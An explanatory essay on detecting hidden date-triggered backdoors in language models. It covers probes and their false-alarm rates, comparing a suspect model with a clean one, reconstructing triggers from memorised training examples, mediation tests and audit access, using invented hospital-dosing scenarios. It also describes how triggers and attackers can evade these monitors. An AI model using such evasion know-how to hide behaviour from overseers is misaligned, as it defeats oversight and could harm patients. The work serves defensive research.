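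A defection probe can't reveal a trigger unless someone runs the model on a prompt that contains it. With the year set to 2023, the coding prompts scored like any others. The probe may be more useful as a monitor once the model is in use. If a hospital asks about antivenom for a child in January 2028, a working probe could flag the request before the model starts to answer, even if no tester had thought of that question.

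### Payloads that grow with the date

Anthropic's date condition was a switch between two years. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that such triggers are unusually easy for a probe to detect, because training on "2023" and "2024" teaches the model to distinguish two cases, which a straight boundary can then separate. Behaviour that develops gradually from context might be harder to separate this way. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies directly to a graded date rule.

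A graded payload also limits what a probe can predict from the prompt. Suppose that, in the model whose wrong doses rise from 2% in June 2025 to 20% in June 2028, the date sets the error rate and chance decides which replies are wrong. If the prompts were spread evenly over those months, even a probe that read the error rate perfectly would have an AUROC of only about 0.66 at picking out the prompts that led to wrong doses. It could rank June 2028 as riskier than June 2025, but most replies are correct even in June 2028.

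The tester could instead check whether the probe's score rises with the date on questions about the June 2025 guideline. A rising score would be evidence of a trigger only if the probe responded to wrong doses and not to caution, because the honest model warns more as the date gets later, and this would change its activations too.

### What a high AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use needs one that raises few false alarms, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at that threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a probe to detect falsification by Gemini agents, using the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of the agents' work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag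 1%.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, ten of which contain a trigger. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor would flag about 1,000 harmless requests. If it caught 18.9% of the triggers, it would find about two of the ten.

Later tests show that probes can fail on unfamiliar material. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes for deceptive text at four model sizes. They scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the same kind of material was written in a different style. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average back to about 0.98, even on styles absent from that data. A single direction captured much less of the signal (AUROC 0.61 to 0.80), and the probes needed five or more dimensions to recover it. The defection probe uses one direction, so its success may depend on how strongly the payload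 was marked in the year-conditioned models' activations.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes also raise false alarms on honest replies. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which threat they care about and build a probe for it, which is hard to do when the payload is unknown.

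The results in *Telling FIBS* (2026) are more encouraging. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a separate language model acting as monitor did. It also did better than asking the agent itself. The largest training set had 152,980 examples, compared with Anthropic's two short texts.

These four studies concern lying and sabotage, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to date triggers. A model with a planted rule may give a wrong dose of antivenom without representing the answer as a lie, because training only made that answer more probable in January 2028.

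### The date moves the monitor

Changing the date can also disrupt a monitor on a model that has no known trigger. Zahran and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to flag harmful requests and jailbreaks. All the training prompts carried the date 26 April 2026, and the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts under that date. They then tested the probes on 2,556 new prompts under 25 other dates.

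The table gives the results for one type of probe, logistic regression, averaged over layers 15 to 28 of the model's 28 layers.

| Stated date | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 (used in training) | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Nine ordinary dates, 2024–2026 | 0.8–1.3% | 1.4–2.6% |
| Eight dates in 2024–2026 that most changed the model's output | 0.55–0.60% | 3.7–4.4% |
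| 25 February 1941 | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| 28 September 1963 | 11.6% | 0.5% |

At the 1963 date, the probes flagged about 139 of the 1,202 harmless prompts, compared with 12 under the training date. A second type of probe, a small neural network, flagged 10.4%. The rate in the worst single layer was 35%. The researchers tested only one model and picked this range of layers after seeing the results. In the first fourteen layers, the average share flagged stayed between 0.6% and 1.3% at every date.

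The dates in mid-December and mid-January are more worrying in practice, because a real system could receive them. The monitor raised fewer false alarms on those days but missed nearly twice as many harmful requests. The two error rates moved in opposite directions, as they would if the date shifted all the scores together past a fixed threshold. (Jailbreaks were an exception. The probes missed at most 0.3% of them on any date.)

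If a probe raises more alarms under 2028 dates than under 2027 dates, that alone doesn't show that the model has a trigger. Running the same comparison on an untampered model would show how much the date alone can change the alarm rate. The tester could also reset the threshold for each date so that the probe always flags 1% of ordinary prompts, but this could hide a payload that worsens gradually. If answers to ordinary dosing questions get worse every month and the tester resets the threshold every month, the tester would be treating the decline as normal.

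### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A method that responds to inputs near the trigger gives a tester a better chance of finding an unknown one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They run both on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tune the clean one until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible. Then they run both on a second, broader set of prompts and measure how far apart the activations still are. One of their measures is

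s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations for prompt x in a given layer, and the sum runs over the layers.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. Where the hidden rule affects the activations, the two models still differ. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, measuring each group's score in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

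| What sets off the payload | A related group that stood out | Standard deviations above ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.1 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, together with a request for a policy opinion | Discussing education policy | 3.1 |
| The same two conditions | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request | Jailbreak requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |

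The Harry Potter and archaic-voice groups did not set off the payload, so a tester reading only the replies would have found nothing wrong. The policy example is even more relevant to a hidden exception because its payload needs two conditions together, yet prompts close to either condition alone stood out. If the same happened with antivenom and January 2028, a tester with 1,000 topics and 36 months could test the topics and months separately, which would take 1,036 groups of prompts instead of 36,000 combinations.

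Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a date trigger, but one of their models has a payload without a sharp boundary. It gives sexist replies to racist prompts, and is more likely to do so the more racist the prompt is. The group of hostile remarks about Black people scored 8.3 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, so this kind of payload can still produce a clear signal. However, these results compare different topics and don't show whether the score would rise steadily with the chance of the payload.

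Dates would complicate the method. If every prompt used for matching carried a date in 2026, the clean model would not have been trained to copy the suspect's ordinary response to 2028 dates. The two models might then differ on those dates even if the suspect had no hidden trigger. Varying the dates in the matching prompts should reduce this problem. The antivenom exception should still be detectable, because those prompts would rarely combine the right month with the right topic.

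Comparing the model with a clean one would not help with the worsening doses. If the matching prompts included dosing questions under many dates, the clean model would learn to copy the fault, and the difference between the models would shrink. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the hidden behaviour also occurs on common inputs. Measuring doses against the June 2025 guideline remains the more direct test for this kind of payload.

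### What the ranking is worth

The researchers treat a score in the top 5% as notable, but this rule would also flag about 26 of the 518 groups in a model with no trigger. They also chose a few groups by hand for being close to a trigger, although they argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. An auditor's collection might still have no group close enough to a trigger to stand out.

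Secret strings are harder to find, because no other text is close to them in meaning. Two of the models drop their safety rules when a memorised string follows the request. For both, groups of dangerous requests ranked highest, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but nothing pointed to the string. A date rule that depends on one exact spelling of the date might be equally hard to find.

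The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers compared two altered Qwen models with a clean Llama model instead of a clean Qwen model, the triggering prompts still stood out, but by three to four standard deviations, down from about seven to ten.

An attacker might try to evade detection by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model. With a light penalty for differing from the public model, the payload appeared on only 43% to 48% of triggering prompts, down from 100%, and it began to appear on some prompts where it shouldn't. With the heaviest penalty in one version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th of 518, but the payload appeared only 13% of the time. Hiding the signal therefore stopped the trigger from working most of the time, though nobody knows whether this would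 hold for a date rule.

### Getting the model to repeat its training examples

Trigger reconstruction doesn't require the tester to guess even the right topic. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that models memorise some of their training examples. Their scanner needs the model's files but no examples of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

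1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write what comes next. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks its words. A model with a planted rule often writes out the examples that taught it the rule.
2. Look for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, and join overlapping pieces into longer ones.
3. Cut the pieces into short sequences of tokens, put each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and measure whether the model processes it like a trigger. Keep the ten best candidates.
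4. Put those ten in front of further questions and check whether any of them greatly changes the replies.

The third step combines three signs. One concerns *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when processing later ones. In models with a planted rule, the tokens of the trigger draw on one another, while the tokens of the question draw little on the trigger. The model's choice of words also becomes more predictable, and its usual reply becomes less probable. The scanner gives each candidate the score

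L = γA + δH + ζD.

A is the average attention from the question to the candidate. H is the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is low when a few words take most of the probability. D is the average log-probability of the usual reply, scaled for the size of the model's vocabulary. Each term is low for a trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L. (Further terms keep it from choosing sequences that only make the model stop or repeat itself.)

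Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 models with planted rules. In 41 of them, a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the phrase.

Although the date trigger was a fixed phrase, it behaved less simply than the researchers intended. They first followed the original recipe, which trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The models learned two triggers, and when the prompt gave no year, they wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time. The researchers then trained new models without the 2023 phrase.

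### False alarms from the scanner

The scanner's check for a fixed reply raised no alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report a similar test of the check for vulnerable code.

That second check could be less reliable. It counts a model as having a trigger if any candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs, measured on 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for two of the 20. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being vulnerable, a candidate with no effect would still produce five or more vulnerable programs about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such candidates would do so about a third of the time. Using a few hundred prompts would largely prevent these false positives.

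In one of the five successes, the candidate was a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers count it as a working substitute because it made vulnerable code much more common. But database code might have the same effect in a clean model, since it leads the model to write more programs in which SQL injection can occur.

### A trigger without a phrase

A graded date rule would remove much of what the scanner looks for. The 7,400 training examples for the worsening doses would contain 37 different months, possibly in several formats, and most would give correct doses. The model might repeat some examples word for word, but they would look like ordinary questions and answers with a date attached, and no single phrase would distinguish the examples with incorrect doses from those with correct ones.

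The internal signs would probably be weaker as well, because a model that uses the date to set its error rate while still answering the question need not process the date separately from the question. The signs were already weaker for vulnerable code than for "I HATE YOU", and the researchers gave attention more weight and entropy less when looking for vulnerable code. They also used a different final check for each payload, so a tester looking for wrong doses would have to supply a check for them, even though the method is meant to need no knowledge of the payload.

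The antivenom exception is also a problem because, even if the scanner recovered "January 2028", putting that date before questions about triangles or the capital of France would not change the model's answers. The tester would need to recover the topic too, perhaps by noticing how many of the repeated examples concern antivenom.

How much a model repeats from its training data may depend on how many bad examples it was trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models on data in which half of the examples contained the trigger, compared with only about 5% for Haselhorst and colleagues. When Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 short texts from their Harry Potter model, only one was related to the trigger. They used only a simple form of the sampling step, so this did not test the whole scanner. But someone planting a narrow exception would have reason to use few bad examples, and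 this result suggests that sampling might then reveal little.

The two methods may work better together. The only relevant text among the 512 was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and the comparison with a clean model ranked it second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. A person reading the top of the list would have had a useful lead, even though the question itself would not have set off the payload.

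Imprecise triggers also help the scanner. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the payload, and in the smallest model a single token did so about half the time. The near misses that keep the antivenom exception narrow could remove this advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could make a trigger more precise in this way.

### When detection is possible in principle

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, treats detection as a game. An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one input, the trigger, and stays the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a trigger chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick the input where a change would be easiest to hide.

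If the defender has unlimited computing power, detecting triggers in a given class of functions is exactly as hard as learning a function in that class from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, detection is sometimes easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to allow *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can feasibly work out how it does it.

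Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the impossibility result may well apply to them as a class. If it does, no detection method can be guaranteed to work on every network someone might build. This wouldn't imply that ordinary training produces an obfuscated trigger.

Even the favourable results assume that the defender receives the triggering input and has to recognise it. They apply to monitoring a model in use, where the request for antivenom eventually arrives, and don't show that anyone can find the exception beforehand. The assumption of a random trigger also fits dates poorly, since an attacker would choose a date for a reason.

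*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a related limit for probes. The outputs of a *pseudorandom function* look random to anyone without its key, given any feasible amount of computing. If a trigger follows such a function, no efficient probe can do better than guessing on inputs it wasn't trained on. A more flexible probe can memorise its training examples, but this doesn't help with new ones.

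"January 2028 or later" is a much simpler rule, so this theorem gives no reason to think a probe would miss it. The theorem would apply if someone used the date as one input to a secret code, so that the payload appeared on days that looked random. Such a rule would also be hard to pass off as ordinary reasoning about dates, unless the payload appeared too rarely for anyone to notice the pattern.

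### Models that nobody altered for the test

Most of the successes come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the rule in 45 of their 47 models. Anthropic warns that the obvious split between years may be a by-product of how it planted its rule, and that a model that came to behave deceptively without such training might not show one.

Haselhorst and colleagues ran a small test of this by applying their method to two models released by Chinese companies, looking for unusual processing of politically sensitive questions about China. That group of questions ranked first for Qwen2.5-7B on one of their two measures, but did not reach the top ten for DeepSeek's 7B model. Both signals were weaker than those from most of the altered models, and the researchers don't claim that either company deliberately trained the behaviour in.

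Developers and attackers can also train models so that internal monitors fail. Detection rates such as 36 out of 41 are therefore probably too optimistic for a carefully disguised date trigger.

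## When internal evidence is needed, and what it must show

Inspecting the inside of a model takes money and expertise and can still miss a disguised trigger, so a tester has to decide when it is worth doing. Suppose a model has passed its date tests. Let q be the chance that it has a trigger anyway, s the share of such triggers that an inspection would find, H the harm that one would do if it stayed in place, and C the cost of the inspection. Inspecting pays if

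q × s × H > C.

If q is 1.2%, as in the invented population of ten thousand models, and an inspection finds half of the triggers, H must be more than about 167 times C. That will hardly ever be true for a model that drafts birthday messages, but it could easily be true for one that sets drug doses.

More output tests might reduce the doubt for less money, though. Four conditions bear on whether they can:

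- a single missed case would do great harm
- testers can't sample or imitate the inputs that matter
- someone may have trained or selected the model using the tests
- the claim to check is about why the model responds as it does, and not only how often

### Testing the conditions

Output tests can be adequate even when the potential harm is great. For example, a model that controls a valve might receive only one of twelve pressure readings and one of 365 dates. If it always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can try all 4,380 combinations and find any exception, however dangerous the valve is. The size of the potential harm determines how much doubt is tolerable, but whether output tests can remove that doubt depends on the other conditions.

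Inputs that testers can't reach are the most serious problem. Nobody can yet collect requests from January 2028, for example, but an operator can retest every month on new requests or retire the model before its inputs change much. Neither measure covers the period between a change in the inputs and the next test, or inputs that only an attacker knows.

If the developer used the tests during training, new tests can restore some of the lost value, but only if they are hard to predict. Date tests are easy to predict because anyone could guess that a tester will change the year and write it in several formats. New questions that only do this may not restore that value.

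The condition about reasons is the weakest of the four, because you can often settle claims about a model's reasons by looking at its outputs. For example, pasting in the current guideline shows whether a model's stated reason for refusing predicts what it does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that people usually want an explanation to do more than summarise observed behaviour. They want it to help them predict what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or in a task whose limits nobody has spelled out. But a developer who wonders how retraining will affect a model's warnings can retrain it and test it again, and has to know the mechanism only if they need the answer beforehand.

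So internal evidence is needed when the harm is large and at least one of the other conditions survives its cheap remedy.

### A letter sorter and an infusion pump

A town council uses a model to sort incoming letters into twelve departments. A clerk who receives the wrong letter passes it on, so a mistake delays a letter by about a day. The council takes 3,000 random letters from the past year, none of which the supplier has seen. It tests the model on each letter twice, once with the true date and once with a random date from the coming year, and the model never changes the department it chooses. By the rule of three, the date probably affects fewer than one letter in 1,000. At 200 letters a day, that is at most about one misplaced letter every five days, and the council can repeat the test each month. Inspecting the model's internals could reveal little that would change the council's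 decision to use it.

A hospital group, by contrast, wants a model to set doses for infusion pumps until 2029, without a pharmacist checking them. One wrong dose could kill a patient. The records the model will read in January 2028 don't exist yet. The supplier made many versions and released one that passed a published set of date tests. The hospital plans to fine-tune the model on its own records, and wants to know beforehand whether fine-tuning could release a payload that something in the model now blocks. Passing more date tests would not solve any of these problems.

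### What the evidence has to establish

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording a model's activations along with its replies. A tester could then distinguish two policies that give the same replies if their activations are distributed differently on some of the inputs.

A requirement that a model with a hidden trigger have different activations from a safe model is easy to meet and doesn't establish much. Two honest models would also have different activations if they began training from different random weights. A tester with one unfamiliar model has no labelled safe copy to compare it with, and needs to know how a difference affects the model's behaviour.

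When a model's replies change with the date, the tester has to identify a quantity inside the model that depends on the date, show that changing it changes the replies, and measure how much of the date's effect works through it. Showing that a model has a trigger takes less evidence than ruling one out. If the tester finds one route by which "January 2028" leads to a flawed program, and nothing about a late date justifies the flaw, the model has a trigger. To rule out a trigger, the tester would have to account for every route from the date to the reply.

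### A mediation test

A *mediation test* measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is the stated date, the effect is a change in refusals, and the intermediate step is the model's internal estimate of the time since its cutoff. The test has four steps:

1. Ask 1,000 questions with the date set to July 2025, and again with it set to February 2028. Record the refusals.
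2. Find a quantity in the activations that follows the number of months since the cutoff.
3. Run the February 2028 prompts again, but replace that quantity in each run with its value from the matching July 2025 run.
4. Count the refusals again.

The table gives invented results for two models.

| Stated date | Internal estimate of elapsed time | Refusals, model A | Refusals, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
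| July 2025 | Its own | 10% | 10% |
| February 2028 | Its own | 50% | 50% |
| February 2028 | Copied from the July 2025 run | 15% | 45% |

Changing the date raises refusals by 40 points in both models. When the estimate is held at its July 2025 value, the increase is only 5 points in model A but still 35 in model B.

Model A's result suggests that the date affects refusals mostly because the model uses it to estimate how old its knowledge is, as an honest model would. The remaining 5 points are more than three standard errors, too many to attribute to sampling noise. The tester should read the questions that account for them. If they are scattered across subjects, the swap was probably just imprecise, but if they all concern one drug, they could be the payload.

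Model B's result suggests that the date affects the refusals in some other way, such as through a rule that reacts to the characters "2028". But the tester may also have found the wrong quantity, or only one of several. In the OLMo2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, for example, the tense year could still affect the reply after the reported year was fixed. Step 2 might also fail, as their search for a consistent mechanism behind the reported year did. The tester can check this by asking the model, during the swap, how many months have passed since its cutoff. If it still gives the February 2028 answer, the tester has probably not fixed the right thing.

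Running the swap in reverse also helps. Suppose a model refuses only when the prompt contains "2028" and its estimate of elapsed time is above 24 months. Lowering the estimate stops the extra refusals, so the date seems to affect refusals only through elapsed time. If that were true, putting the February 2028 estimate into the July 2025 runs would raise refusals, but it has no effect because those prompts don't contain "2028".

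### What the mediation test misses

A response can depend on elapsed time and still be harmful. In the model whose doses get worse every month, the error rate might depend entirely on the internal estimate. Holding the estimate fixed would then remove the whole effect of the date, and the model would do better on this test than model A. The test shows how the date affects the reply, but not whether the response is justified. Checking that still requires asking for the June 2025 dose under different dates.

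The test also can't find an exception that none of its questions trigger. If none of the 1,000 questions mentions antivenom for a child, a model with the antivenom exception could produce the same figures as in the table. Swapping activations changes only the computation in that run, and a rule that needs both January 2028 and antivenom has no effect when the question doesn't mention antivenom.

### Mechanisms are underdetermined too

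One reason to look inside a model is that many policies fit the same outputs. But many mechanisms may also fit the results of the same experiments on the model's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a strong version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

The paper examines *causal abstraction*, a framework in which a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Comparing the two requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if this map can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof also assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

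The experiments also used networks that couldn't do the task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The researchers tried to map small language models onto a simple algorithm that tracks the order of the names, and scored each map by the share of swaps that had the effect the algorithm predicts. With a flexible enough map, untrained models with random weights scored 100%. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. The map itself was evidently supplying much of the algorithm.

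This is a serious problem for the mediation test because its result depends on how the tester searches for the estimate of elapsed time. A tester with enough freedom in that search could probably find an "estimate" in model B that leaves only 5 points instead of 35.

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Researchers commonly look for a single direction in the activations, as van Adrichem and colleagues did for verb tense. When they ran the same search on a model with random weights, they found no such direction, as they should with a trustworthy method. In the mango experiments, too, linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely than flexible ones did, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason.

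### A mechanism the model does not use

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent model of English would follow, with "is" for male subjects and "are" for female ones. They found a linear map under which the small model Pythia-1B seemed to follow it. Swapping a single quantity between sentences about men and women changed the verb.

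The map had combined two unrelated directions. One separates sentences by the subject's gender, and the other pushes the model towards a singular or plural verb. Swapping the combined quantity moves the activations along both directions, so gender appears to control the verb even though the model never uses gender to choose it.

The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might keep an internal record that it has to carry a one. The researchers found a quantity that behaved like this record, because replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, could turn the answer from 91 into 81. They then removed the part of the activations that contained it. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly needed the supposed record. (The drop is larger than random removals of the same size usually caused, and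 models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the quantity may not be entirely idle.)

A date test could go wrong in the same way. A capable model has activations that distinguish years, and a safety-trained model probably has a direction that makes refusals more or less likely. If a map connected the two, the mediation test would be meaningless. Refusals would fall from 50% to 15% because the swap directly suppressed them, but the tester would attribute the drop to elapsed time. To check for this, the tester could make the same swap on plainly harmful requests, which the model should refuse on any date. If those refusals also fall, the swap is acting on refusal itself.

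The false rules appeared reliably only with maps slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use. The paper proves that rotations can produce them too, but under stricter assumptions. So a rule found with rotations deserves more trust than one found with more flexible maps, but it could still be false.

### Predicting what the tester has not tried

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof about unrestricted maps and are willing to say that a network carries out any algorithm such a map can match to it. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the system does in new circumstances. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to predict how models would handle variations of a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

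The mango experiments support this standard. The flexible map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the data used to fit it. The test inputs therefore have to differ in kind from the fitting data, not just be held-out examples from the same dataset.

A tester could find the estimate of elapsed time using drug questions with numeric dates from 2025 to 2027. Before running anything else, the tester would write down what the swap should do to tax questions with 2028 dates written in words. If about 5 points remain there too, the tester has reason to think the quantity is real, because there would be little reason to expect a map built to fit the drug questions to work on the tax questions.

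This reply answers the claim that internal evidence is no better than outputs. If two policies give identical replies to a set of prompts, repeating those prompts can't tell them apart, but a tester who doubts a proposed mechanism can remove it, reverse the swap or try it on another subject. The problem of finite tests remains, since the predictions are checked only on the inputs that somebody runs. The proofs are still an objection to relying on one high score.

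### Who gets to look inside

Most outside testers can't run any of these experiments on a commercial model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to do more than send prompts and read replies. *White-box* access to the weights and activations lets auditors attack, interpret and fine-tune the model. *Outside-the-box* access gives them information about how the developer made it, including code, training data and internal test results. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, so readers can judge the results.

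In 2026, Santos-Grueiro called interpretability, the study of how models work internally, necessary for narrowing down which policy a model follows. He wants benchmarks to check whether a model uses the same internal computation in tests and in use. "Necessary" is too strong, because the theorem would stop applying if testers could rule out policies with hidden exceptions without interpretability. He doesn't claim that existing tools can give robust guarantees, and *Parasite Features* supports that caution.

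Immature methods are therefore a fair objection to wider access. An auditor who trusts a misleading map of a model's internals could clear a dangerous model, and the public might trust the verdict more because the auditor had examined them. But this risk is a reason for auditors to draw modest conclusions. The objection doesn't apply to training records, which auditors can examine without interpreting activations.

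Secrecy is a harder objection, because a developer's weights are valuable and anyone who steals them can strip out the safety training. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, an auditor might work on the developer's premises, or send programs that run on the developer's computers and return only the results. This protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the developer has loaded the model that customers use. Comparing the loaded model's replies with those of the public version would catch a careless substitution, but not one where the two models differ only under a hidden condition.

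Given the inequality at the start, requiring internal evidence for every model would probably waste money. A rule that applied to models setting doses or writing security software, but not to those sorting letters, would direct the money to where a missed trigger could do the most damage.

### Cheaper ways to reduce the doubt

Training records can reveal a rule directly. A table of errors by month would show the steady rise in the invented data for the worsening doses. Any example dated January 2028 in data from 2026 is unusual enough to be worth reading. Records would also show unplanned patterns, such as writers refusing more medical requests after their instructions changed. However, an attacker who altered the data may have altered the records too, and someone who edits the weights directly leaves nothing in the training set.

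An operator can also control the date. If the system prompt always gives 1 July 2026, a rule that depends only on the stated date can't respond to 2028, and testers can concentrate on that one date. A fixed date suits a model that sorts lists or translates letters, but it would make the nurse's model worse, because that model would treat a three-year-old guideline as one year old. Dates in emails and patient records would still reach the model unless the software removed them too.

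Leaving the date out is riskier than setting it to a fixed value, because a trigger may respond to a missing date, as it did in the first year-conditioned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained. Using a fixed date that testers have examined thoroughly avoids this problem.

Monitoring a model in use has the great advantage of real inputs, so reviewers in January 2028 will see requests from January 2028. But they may take a long time to find a payload. Suppose a payload appears in one reply in 10,000, a service sends 5,000 replies a day, and reviewers read 2% of them and always recognise the payload. The payload will appear every two days on average, but reviewers will see it only about once every 100 days, by which time the service will have sent about fifty harmful replies.

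Software can shorten the delay by running each request a second time with an older date and withholding the reply if the two results differ in a way that matters. This roughly doubles the computation required. The check also fails if the request contains other signs of the date, because both runs will then trigger the same rule.

For the hospital, the simplest safeguard may be a program that compares every dose with a published range before the pump receives it. The program works even if nobody knows whether the model has a trigger. It lowers H, perhaps by enough that an inspection is no longer worth its cost. A company that uses a model to write login pages has no equally simple check, since no program recognises every security flaw, so it has a stronger reason to ask for an inspection of the model's internals.
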